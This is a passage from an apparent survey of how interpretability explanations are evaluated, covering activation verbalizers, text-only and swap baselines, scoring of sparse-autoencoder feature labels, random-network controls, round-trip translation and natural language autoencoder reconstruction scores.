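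Scores for summaries have a related problem. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) compared two trained metrics, meant to detect when a summary contradicts its article, with a simple measure of the length of the passages a summary copies from the article. This measure matched human ratings as closely as DAE, the better of the two metrics, did. DAE's scores also correlated more strongly with the copying measure (0.76) than with the human ratings (0.38). Copied text usually doesn't contradict the article, so copying is a useful sign of accuracy until the summaries being compared all use their own words. Among summarization systems that rarely copied and were mostly accurate, DAE did worse than chance, picking the more faithful of two systems only 38% of the time.

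### A verbalizer against a reader of the text

The sentinel for a verbalizer is a model that answers the same questions without any activation. Li and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested two verbalization methods against such a baseline. They gave the first, Patchscopes, a single activation. The second, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), is Pan and colleagues' method for training a verbalizer on LatentQA, and it inserts the activations of all the tokens at one layer.

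The benchmark, which earlier work on verbalizers had used, contains facts such as "the currency of the United States is the dollar". The target model processes a text that mentions the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the currency from the activations. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in its first 20 tokens. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave the original model the input text and the question in ordinary words. They ran the test on two small open models, and these are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact:

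| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Ministral (8B) | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Access to the activations brought no overall advantage. Patchscopes did worst, even though it produces one output for each layer of the verbalizer and needed only one of them to be correct. Results varied by task. On Llama 3, LIT was better than the text-only model at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 against 0.76) but worse at naming the country a dish comes from (0.45 against 0.58). Some of LIT's advantage may come from its training to answer briefly, because a wordy model can run out of tokens before it gets to the answer.

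LIT still needed the activations. Its verbalizer never received the text, so the information that the text was about the United States could only come from them. But given that information, the verbalizer could supply "dollar" from its own general knowledge, as the text-only model did. The benchmark can't show whether the target model had also retrieved "dollar", which is what someone studying the target model would want to know.

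Li and colleagues then tested whether the activations contain enough of the text for this route to work. They trained a separate inversion model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from its activations. They applied it to activations from layer 15 of Llama 3, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to a model that had no access to the activations. When the inversion model had the activations of every token, this method averaged 0.64 across the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT, though LIT still did better on the two kinds about athletes.

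The reconstructions were poorer with a single activation. The two-step procedure matched Patchscopes on about half of the kinds of fact and did worse on the others. But Patchscopes benefited from averaging its results over 15 layers, and when Li and colleagues restricted it to layer 15, it generally did worse than the two-step procedure.

Inversion shows that recovering the text would be enough to earn the score, but not that LIT works this way internally. To find out whether an answer draws on information in the target model or in the verbalizer, the experimenter needs two models that contain different information.

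### When the two models know different things

Li and colleagues created this situation with invented people, each with a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, sport, music genre and board game. They fine-tuned a target model on biographies of these people and interviews with them, then asked a verbalizer that had never encountered them to report their attributes from the target model's activations.

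In the first version of the data, the attributes matched the stereotypes associated with the names, and LIT named the country correctly 72% of the time, twice as often as the text-only model. In the second version, the researchers shuffled the attributes so that names no longer predicted them, and LIT's accuracy for the country fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. LIT was apparently guessing from the name, so its 72% on the first version is weak evidence that it was reporting what the target model had learned.

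In the third version, both the people and their attributes were pure fantasy, so no stereotype could help. Li and colleagues tested three arrangements, and the accuracies here are averages over the six attributes:

| Which model learned the fantasy facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Only the target model | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Both models | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.37 | 0.27 |

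In the last arrangement, the target model does not know the fantasy facts, so a verbalizer that reported only the target model's knowledge would score zero. Both methods scored about as well as they did when the target model knew the facts. The small increase is not meaningful, because the arrangements may differ in the people they tested, but there is no sign that accuracy depended on the target model's knowledge. This result is equivalent to COMET's 0.85 with the wrong source.

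The zeros in the first row are weaker evidence than they look. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target model had learned the facts, but a model can learn a fact without representing it in the activations that a verbalizer receives. Where both models had learned the facts, the researchers also trained a linear probe, which has no general knowledge, on the target model's activations. It averaged only 0.25, and guessing would score at least 0.1 because each attribute had at most ten possible values. The facts may therefore have been hard to find in those activations. The last row doesn't have this problem, because the correct score there is zero whatever the activations contain. Lucky guesses probably account for part of the scores in that row, but the fantasy answers can only have come from the verbalizer's own training.

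One way to keep the two models' knowledge apart would be to use a verbalizer from a different model family, but when Li and colleagues tried Ministral as a verbalizer for Llama 3, LIT's accuracy on the original benchmark fell to between 0 and 0.20, depending on the kind of fact. Most verbalizers are therefore copies of their target model, so the two share nearly all their knowledge and a correct answer could have come from either.

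It is unclear how far these findings extend to other verbalizers. Li and colleagues used models with 8 billion parameters and mostly question-answering tasks, and they didn't test activation oracles or NLAs. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named about a fifth of the secret words that only the target model had been taught. This suggests that a verbalizer can sometimes report knowledge it doesn't share, but a score on a general-knowledge benchmark is not evidence of this.

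### What reading the input back can show

A defender of these benchmarks could reply that reading the input back out of an activation is an achievement, because a model doesn't have to preserve its input at every layer and position. In Dingeto's experiment, a probe at a single position recovered only a small part of what the text contained. If a verbalizer can correctly report from an activation at layer 15 that the text was about the United States, then this information is still present after 15 layers of processing, which nobody could have known from the text alone.

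The reply is sound, and Li and colleagues accept much of it. They write that such benchmarks can show whether the target model has removed information about the input, but not whether it has added any. Knowing what was removed can be useful. Suppose a medical assistant gives dangerous advice to a patient who mentioned an allergy at the start of the conversation. If no method can find the allergy in the activations just before the answer, the model may have discarded it. If the allergy is easy to find there, the problem is probably how the model used the information.

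A verbalizer may mention a detail because it is likely in context, not because it survived in the model's internals. Experimenters can test this by changing the detail in the input, say from penicillin to aspirin, and checking whether the answer changes with it. Failing to recover the detail doesn't show that it was lost, because the verbalizer may just be bad at reading that kind of information.

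We can't conclude anything about a model's beliefs, plans or reasons from the fact that its activations preserve the input. If a paper reports 64% accuracy on facts about currencies and athletes, the score measures how well a verbalizer can tell what a text was about, so it doesn't support a claim about how well the verbalizer explains the model's computation.

### Two controls

The first control is a text-only baseline, a model that receives all the text the target model had processed up to that point but none of its activations. It should be as capable as the verbalizer, have similar training in answering questions, and work under the same length limits. Otherwise the comparison partly measures which model writes shorter answers. For explanations that don't answer a question, a language model can write an explanation from the text alone, to be scored in the same way. Fraser-Taliente and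 colleagues used explanations of this type, guessed by Claude, to start off their NLAs. Tests of whether an explanation helps someone predict the target model's behaviour also need the baseline, since a reader may predict just as well from the text.

Comparing the two methods question by question is best, because methods with the same average score can succeed on different questions. Li and colleagues used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one method answered correctly. The questions that only the verbalizer gets right are the most likely to involve something the text doesn't supply, and they are few enough for a person to look through.

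The second control is a swap test, which replaces the activation with one from an unrelated text and checks whether the score falls. To test a scoring method, the experimenter keeps the explanation and scores it against the wrong activation, as Gain and colleagues did when they scored translations against the wrong sources. If the score hardly moves, it mostly reflects the explanation's wording. To test a verbalizer, the experimenter keeps the question and gives the verbalizer the wrong activation. If the score hardly moves in this test, the verbalizer is answering from the question and its own knowledge.

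The two controls catch different faults, so passing one is not enough. A verbalizer might answer 70% of questions correctly, but only 20% when given activations from unrelated texts, so it clearly depends on the activations. If a text-only model answers 68% correctly, however, a reader could have got almost all of the same information from the text. LIT's results on Llama 3 probably follow this pattern, although Li and colleagues didn't report swapping in activations from unrelated texts.

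A swap test is easy when the replacement activation comes from a text on another subject, because a score can pass by responding to the general topic. Denamganaï's reconstruction score, for instance, detected explanations of other activations far more reliably than false claims about the right activation. The test is harder when the replacement comes from a nearly identical text, or from another model that processed the same text.

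Li and colleagues suggest a test of this harder kind. The experimenter collects inputs to which the target model and the verbalizer, each working normally, give different answers. They may disagree because of fine-tuning or because one model's training data ends later. The verbalizer then answers again, this time with the target model's activations. If it now gives the target model's answer, that answer probably came from the activations, since the verbalizer didn't give it when it had only the text and its own knowledge.

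## Scoring a feature label by predicting when the feature fires

Researchers can check a feature label more directly than a description of a single activation. They record how strongly the feature fires on every token in a large collection of text, and a good label should let someone predict those values. Because the values come from the target model, the score depends on the feature being explained. But a feature is inactive on nearly all text, and practical tests cover only a small sample, so a score means little unless the reader knows how the researchers chose that sample.

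### Simulating a feature from its label

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 write and score labels for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL. Others then applied the procedure to the features of sparse autoencoders. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out one version:

1. Take 50,000 fragments of web text, each 64 tokens long, and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
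2. Show GPT-4 fragments on which the feature fires strongly, and ask it for a label.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the label and ten other fragments without their activations. Five contain very high activations, and five come at random from the fragments where the activation varies at all. GPT-3.5 predicts the activation on each token.
4. Correlate the predicted activations with the real ones.

Step 3 is called simulation, and the correlation is the simulation score. If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

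r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ).

Suppose the label is "apologies", and treat each word as one token:

| | They | apologised | for | the | delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.94, although the prediction is wrong about "for" and "delay", because the one large value outweighs the small ones.

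According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but the vast majority of labels scored poorly. The paper's list of contributions credits Leo Gao with first noticing that the labels were too broad. Modest scores are still normal. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.43 for existing labels of features in Llama 3.1 (8B). They also trained models to write labels from a feature's direction alone, without seeing any text on which it fires. Some of these labels scored 0.45 to 0.46, so the existing labels, which served as the reference, were not the best possible by this measure.

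### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model has to predict a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, replaced it with yes-or-no questions. They reasoned that because a sparse feature is usually inactive, predicting whether it fires matters more than predicting how strongly.

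In detection, the scoring model is given the label and several short excerpts, and predicts which excerpts the feature fires on. In fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the tokens the feature fires on. With Llama 3.1 (70B) as the scoring model and 100 excerpts per feature, the researchers estimated that scoring 100,000 features would cost $588 by detection, $676 by fuzzing and at least $3,600 by simulation.

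A label can score very differently on fuzzing and detection. One that began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it identified the right kind of word. It scored only 0.43 on detection, where guessing would give 0.5, because it was too vague about the contexts in which those verbs made the feature fire.

Paulo and colleagues also compared the scores with human ratings of 81 labels. Fuzzing agreed best with the ratings (a rank correlation of 0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). But the raters judged how well a label described a given excerpt, with options ranging from "not related to the text" to a full description of the active tokens. Those options suit excerpts on which the feature fires. A rater who sees only such excerpts cannot notice that the label also fits many excerpts on which the feature does not fire.

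### A label ten times too broad

Suppose a feature fires on 0.1% of tokens, and its label fits all of those plus another 0.9%. In a million tokens, the feature fires on 1,000 and the label fits 10,000. Someone who predicted that the feature fires wherever the label fits would be wrong on 9,000 of those 10,000 tokens.

A balanced test takes half its examples from tokens where the feature fires and half at random from tokens where it is silent. The label is correct on every example in the firing half. It wrongly fits 9,000 of the 999,000 silent tokens, or 0.9%, so it is correct on 99.1% of the silent half. Its accuracy on the whole test is about 99.5%.

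Two standard measures separate the errors. Recall is the share of firing tokens that the label fits, here 100%. Precision is the share of fitting tokens on which the feature fires, here 10%. Let p be the share of all tokens on which the feature fires, and f the share of silent tokens that the label wrongly fits. For a label with perfect recall,

balanced accuracy = 1 − f/2

precision = p / (p + f(1 − p)).

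The rarity of the feature, p, appears only in the formula for precision. When p is tiny, even a small f ruins precision and barely changes accuracy:

| Share of tokens the label fits | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (exactly right) | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 95% | 1% |
| 50% | 75% | 0.2% |

The test catches labels that fit almost anything. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature for food and leftovers that their pipeline once labelled with a rambling sentence about prepositions, articles and possession. That label scored 0.54 on detection, while a label about food scored 0.89. The test misses labels that name a recognisable topic but cover far too much of it, such as "legal language" for a feature that fires only on citations of one statute. These labels also read well, so a person reviewing them has no reason to doubt them.

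Tests on whole excerpts are somewhat stricter, because a broad label is more likely to fit a longer text by mistake. If the tokens in the example were scattered independently through excerpts of 32 tokens, the label would fit about a quarter of the silent excerpts. Its accuracy would be 87%, and its excerpt-level precision would be 11%. Real words cluster by topic, so the true accuracy would probably be between 87% and 99.5%.

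Small tests make the problem worse. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) scores each label on 20 excerpts, ten active and ten silent, which is typical of recent practice. With ten random silent tokens, the label in the example would get a perfect score 91% of the time. Even with 100, the label would have a 40% chance of fitting none of them, and the test could not then distinguish it from an exact label.

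Using tokens in their natural proportions doesn't help if the score is still accuracy. The broad label would be right on about 99.1% of tokens, but a label that matched no tokens would be right on about 99.9%.

### How the choice of examples raises the score

Random negatives are easy because they rarely contain anything close to what the label describes. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features fire on less than 0.1% of their data. If a feature fires on "bank" only in texts about rivers, a random excerpt where it doesn't fire is unlikely to contain "bank", so the test can rarely distinguish the label "the word 'bank'" from "river banks".

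Testing a label only on strongly activating examples hides the opposite error, where the label leaves out cases in which the feature fires more weakly. When Paulo and colleagues' labelling model was given only the strongest examples of one feature, it described a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given examples from the feature's whole range, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. Tested across the whole range, the narrow label scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93. A test that used only the strongest examples would not have shown the difference. In line with this, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower simulation scores on random fragments alone than on the usual mixture of top and random fragments.

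The labelling model's own knowledge is a third source of error, because the model tends to generalise from a few members of a familiar category to the whole category. One GPT-2 XL neuron had the label "days of the week", but fired on "Wednesday" in one test sentence and not on "Thursday" in another. Examples containing "Monday" and "Wednesday" are enough for a model to produce a label that covers the whole week. Such a label can still score well, because the scoring model knows the same categories and easily recognises the active examples, and few of the random examples mention a Thursday.

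Rewording a label without changing its meaning should not change its score. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026) tested this on about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. It reports a reliability coefficient, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A coefficient of 1 means every feature keeps its score, and values near 0 mean the scores are mostly noise.

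| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |
| Random draw of activating examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |

Each cell gives Pythia first and Apertus second. Rewording has little effect on simulation and detection scores, as it should, but it does affect fuzzing scores, even though fuzzing agreed best with Paulo and colleagues' human raters. All three scores depend heavily on which examples are drawn. Averages over many features are fairly stable, so the scores are safer for describing a whole set of labels than for picking out the best ones. The coefficient also falls when features differ little from one another, so the low values may partly reflect a sample of similar features.

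### High-scoring labels under a stricter test

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured precision and recall directly. They drew 300 labels at random from those scoring at least 0.8 in OpenAI's collection. For precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each into a sentence. The researchers then counted how often the neuron fired on them. For recall, they searched a large corpus for tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the label.

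Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The F1 score, an average of the two that is high only when both are high, was 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the real labels contained information. Among the 300, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), but the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and a range that narrow makes any relationship hard to see.

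Huang and colleagues held the labels to a stricter standard than OpenAI had claimed they met. They counted any activation above zero as firing, whereas OpenAI had said only that the labels accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. This difference probably explains part of the low recall. It doesn't explain the precision, since about a third of the phrases that fitted a label produced no activation at all.

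Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons as their labels suggest. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a group of neurons represents the year, giving those neurons the values they have when the year in the prompt is 2000 should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran such tests for numbers, verbs, places and expressions of time. They chose the neurons by GPT-4's labels and scores, at random, or by how closely each neuron's activations followed the relevant words in the test prompts.

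Editing neurons chosen by their labels mostly had no more effect than editing random ones. The exception was numbers, where neurons chosen by their labels did better than random ones but far worse than those chosen by their activations. The researchers also found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer. Part of the problem may therefore be analyzing neurons individually, because a model can spread a concept over hundreds of them.

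### Which scores fall when a label gets worse

A score should fall when someone makes a correct label worse. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) ran two tests of this on 18 scores. They used neurons and probes from vision and language models, each with a concept that described it well and a record marking which inputs contained that concept. In the missing labels test, they removed the marks from about half of the inputs that contained the concept, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra labels test, they also marked inputs that lacked the concept, roughly doubling the number marked, which imitates a label that is too broad.

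A score passed on a neuron if it fell by more than 0.001, on a scale where the whole range of the score is 1. These are the shares of neurons on which some of the scores passed:

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| AUC | 95% | 59% |
| Correlation, top and random examples | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, all examples | 99% | 100% |
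| F1 | 94% | 100% |

AUC, which many papers use for detection and fuzzing, is the chance that an active example ranks above an inactive one. On 41% of neurons, AUC hardly changed when the label became twice as broad as it should be. Recall never changed, which matters because showing people a neuron's strongest examples and asking whether the label fits measures recall.

The cause is rare firing, as in the worked example. In simulations with ideal neurons that fired on more than 10% of inputs, every score except recall changed in response to the extra labels. As the neurons fired less often, the change in accuracy and AUC shrank towards zero.

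Bills and colleagues' correlation formula passes both checks on a representative sample, but fails with their choice of examples, half of which come from the strongest activations. In another test, Oikarinen and colleagues measured how well each score separated correct from incorrect labels for neurons of known function. On this measure, correlation reached 0.88 out of 1 with all examples but 0.66 with the top-and-random mixture. The mixture is popular because it takes less computation. For a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, a representative sample of 10,000 tokens contains only about ten where the feature is active.

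Passing both checks is a minimum requirement, as Oikarinen and colleagues say. They gave the extra labels to random inputs, whereas a real label that is too broad usually adds related inputs. But the results were almost the same when they used real broader categories.

### Labels for a network with random weights

An accurate label with a high score may still describe nothing that the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random copy can't do anything useful with language, so it serves as a baseline here, as a text-only baseline does for a verbalizer.

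Llama 3.1 (70B) wrote labels for 100 features from each autoencoder and scored them by fuzzing. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance. The test can therefore detect a complete lack of structure, but it did not reliably distinguish trained models from random ones.

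A network with random weights still produces similar activations each time it processes the same word, so an autoencoder can find features that respond to particular words. Heap and colleagues show some of these features with their labels. One feature's strongest examples all contain the word "tasks", and its label begins "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs". Another responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and is labelled "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". The labelling model added these concepts, which a random network could not have learned.

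A label such as "the word 'papers'" can accurately describe a feature in a random network, in which case its high score is correct. Heap and colleagues accept this, and they don't claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They object to treating a high average score as evidence of learned computation.

Other comparisons did find a gap between trained and random networks. In an earlier study of one-layer models, Bricken and colleagues found that automatic scores separated the two well, and Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models. Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that language differs from chess because rare words correspond to rare concepts before any network has processed them.

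Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, which the average score misses. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, whereas features of random models mostly still responded to one or a few tokens. Only trained models had many features that responded to a variety of words and also had a high-scoring label. A researcher can therefore report this spread next to the score, or compare the score with that of a random network.

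Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language models intact and randomized part of each autoencoder instead. They froze that part at its random values, or let it change only slightly, and trained the rest. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The restricted versions still learned something from real activations, so they are less random than Heap and colleagues' networks. But the gap is small, so a high score can't show that an autoencoder has found the directions the model itself uses.

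### Harder negatives and newly written texts

If all the silent examples in the worked example came from the 9,000 tokens that the label wrongly fits, the label's accuracy would drop from 99.5% to 50%. Researchers don't know in advance which tokens those are, but they can look for them where a similar feature fires. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on up to 50 random silent excerpts and, separately, on up to 50 silent excerpts where a feature with a similar direction is active. Two models from different companies write labels and test each other's, which prevents a model from scoring a label higher for matching its own phrasing. The models still share knowledge, such as the days of the week.

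A score on hard negatives helps choose between labels, but it depends on how hard the negatives are, so scores can't be compared between papers that select negatives differently. The score also doesn't estimate precision on ordinary text.

Another approach is to write new texts that should activate the feature and check whether it fires. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) reports eight features with automatic scores above 0.9 that never fired on such texts. Three of them may have failed to fire because the new texts opened with the activating phrase, with no context before it. Some other features fired reliably on the new texts but had low automatic scores, even though they looked easy to interpret.

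Newly written texts help expose labels that are too broad, but they are poor at exposing labels that are too narrow. If a feature labelled "black cats" also fires on ginger cats, a model asked to write about black cats will never produce an example that shows this. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise against relying on such texts alone.

### Testing what a feature does to the output

Even a label that predicts every activation describes only the inputs that make the feature fire. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might help to count sentences, and the label "full stops" fits both.

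Paulo and colleagues' intervention score addresses this by changing the feature while the model writes. A scoring model then reads the altered text x′ and an ordinary text x, and the score is the average of

log p(label | x′) − log p(label | x).

The intervention score is high when the altered text makes the label much easier to guess. The strength of the intervention has to stay fixed, since a strong enough one can make a model repeat one word, which is easy to describe. One feature of Gemma 2 (9B) made the model write words associated with reputation, although its input label scored only 0.6 on detection. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. A low score on the usual tests may therefore mean that the label describes what activates the feature when it should describe the feature's effect on the output.

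*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) uses both kinds of test and writes labels from the words a feature makes more likely. *FADE* (2025) gives each label four scores. As *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes them, clarity tests whether texts written from the label activate the feature. Responsiveness and purity compare activations on existing texts with a model's ratings of how well each text fits the label. Faithfulness applies the same ratings to text written while the researchers alter the feature. The ratings run from 0 to 2, and the method discards the 1s, so texts that only partly fit a vague label don't count against it.

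A feature can fire selectively and still have little effect on the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) finds that features in early layers of two Gemma 2 models tend to be easy to describe by their inputs, while features with a clear effect on the output appear mainly in later layers. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied features in GPT-2 small that fire for particular people's names. The more selectively a feature fired, the less it tended to affect the model's answer (a correlation of −0.56). With fifteen of these features switched off together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts. A detection score would have ranked the most selective features highest, though this result comes from one small model on one task.

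Output tests also need baselines. Korznikov and colleagues also tested how well their autoencoders could make targeted edits to the model's behaviour, and the partly random ones scored 0.73, while the fully trained ones scored 0.72.

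## Scoring an explanation by rebuilding the activation

A feature label applies to many texts, so researchers can test it on texts that its writer never saw. An explanation of a single activation can't be tested this way because it covers only one case. Anthropic's announcement of NLAs therefore counts an explanation as good if a second model can accurately rebuild the activation from it. This is like checking a translation by translating it back and comparing the result with the original. Both methods are attractive because nobody has to judge the explanation or the translation itself.

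### Round-trip translation

People who can't read the target language have long tested translation software with round trips, translating a text into that language and back. *Round-Trip Translation* (Somers, 2005) explains why specialists distrusted the results. One online system turned the idiom "tit for tat" into the meaningless Portuguese *melharuco para o tat*, then turned that back into "tit for tat". Conversely, an acceptable Italian version of "Select this link to look at our home page" came back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page".

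Errors can also cancel when the middle text reads well. Suppose a system treats German *muss nicht* and English "must not" as equivalents. It will mistranslate the tenancy clause into English, then translate "must not" back into *muss nicht*. The final German matches the original, but anyone who reads only the English will believe the landlord is forbidden to repay the deposit early.

Somers tested whether averages over longer texts were more informative. He used five free online systems to translate four texts of about 100 sentences each into another language and back, then compared the BLEU scores of the forward translations with those of the round trips. The correlation across the 20 pairs was −0.04. Another word-matching measure, the F-score, gave a correlation of 0.61, which Somers still considered far too low to be useful. For two of the texts, the system with the best forward translation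 ranked fourth or fifth on the round trip.

This happened because these systems translated word for word when they couldn't analyse a sentence. That garbled the forward translation, but most of the original words reappeared when it was translated back. One returned sentence began "Everyone of which here delighted become us" and still scored 0.59. BLEU scores increase with matching words even when their order is scrambled, so Somers acknowledged that human ratings might have given a different result.

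Later work partly restored confidence in the method. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, compared the original and returned texts by meaning instead of by shared words. Their scores agreed with human judgments better than the quality estimation metrics submitted to WMT in 2019. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, used six versions of recent open models to translate English texts into other languages and back. Their ranking of the models closely matched users' ratings (a rank correlation of 0.94). They attribute the early failures to systems that copied words, and they found much the same ranking on the kinds of phrase that had caused trouble. Copying is still a risk, because a system that leaves the English untouched would score perfectly. *Building Machine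 Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) therefore discards every round trip whose middle text is in the wrong language.

These successes mostly concern rankings of whole systems. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) summarises research finding that round-trip scores based on meaning agree well with human ratings of systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. A good back-translation system can also recover the source's content from a wrong translation, which hides the error. Someone reading an explanation of one activation is in the same position as someone checking one translated sentence.

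### How an NLA works

An NLA makes the round trip from activation to text and back. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build both halves from copies of the target model:

1. The verbalizer receives the rescaled activation in place of one word of a fixed prompt, and writes an explanation of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the explanation. It consists of the target model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a learned linear step that turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original.
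3. The training program measures the squared distance between the original and the guess.

Write h for the activation, scaled to length 1, z for the explanation and R(z) for the reconstructor's guess. The loss is the average squared distance over many activations and explanations:

L = E‖h − R(z)‖².

The size of this number depends on how much the activations vary in the first place, so researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

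FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. If guessing the mean every time gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the NLA's average error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

Some versions also scale the guess to length 1. The squared distance is then 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between the activation and the guess. This distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 2 if they are perpendicular and 4 if they are opposite. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) writes the reward using this formula.

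Training can't start directly from copies of the target model, because the verbalizer has never encountered an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warm-start both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on the texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a model must be "thinking about", which in practice are short summaries of the input. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

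The verbalizer is then trained with reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several explanations of the same activation, and each explanation's reward is the negative of its squared reconstruction error. The update makes the higher-reward explanations more likely. The reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activations from these explanations, and training also penalises the verbalizer for drifting too far from its warm-start behaviour. The NLAs in the study finished with an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

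The reward doesn't require an explanation to be true, or even readable. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. The readable English comes mainly from the warm start and the penalty, so it isn't evidence that the reconstruction reward favours clear or accurate descriptions.

### What the score responds to

Reconstruction scores depend on the source, unlike COMET's score for a translation paired with the wrong text. When Dingeto compared reconstructions with activations from other texts, the average similarity was almost exactly zero. *Cycle consistent activation oracles* (2026) reports a harder version of this check by Chalnev, who independently developed a method much like the NLA. Chalnev used the method to describe each of 1,000 activations and rebuild it from the description, then looked for the nearest match among the thousand.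 The match was the original activation 95.7% of the time. Chalnev warns that this result mostly confirms that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. The topic of a text and its last few words might be enough to pick out one activation among a thousand.

A text-only baseline shows how much of the score can come from those last few words. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the input, with no explanation. It reached an FVE of 0.64 on new documents for activations of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, compared with about 0.8 for an NLA whose verbalizer receives the activations at 12 consecutive positions. A verbalizer that only copied the end of the input could therefore get most of that score. The 12-position verbalizer copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens verbatim from the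 text, compared with 2.8 for the standard NLA.

Bazzani and Mossing don't currently consider copying a major problem, because this NLA did about as well as the standard one on most of their other tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that their verbalizers can't copy the whole input, since the explanations are shorter than the texts used in training. But an FVE of 0.64 is within the range reported for published NLAs, so a score at that level doesn't show that an explanation describes anything beyond the last dozen tokens.

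### Why a false claim can go unpunished

Suppose an activation comes from a tenant's letter of complaint, and the verbalizer writes "a tenant's letter of complaint, written on a Tuesday". Call this explanation z, and let z′ be the same text with "Friday" in place of "Tuesday". If the reconstructor returns the same vector for both, then

‖h − R(z)‖² = ‖h − R(z′)‖²

for any activation h. Both explanations earn the same reward, though at most one of them can be right about the day, so training has no reason to prefer the true one. Dingeto points out that this gap comes from the objective itself and exists whatever the size of the model.

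A reconstructor learns to use a word only to the extent that the word has helped it predict activations. If the activation doesn't contain the day, or if the verbalizer has been guessing days, then the day in the explanation doesn't help predict the activation, and the best prediction ignores it. Unreliable details therefore do little to lower the score. The more often a verbalizer invents days, the less its reconstructor will rely on them, and the less each further invention will add to the reconstruction error.

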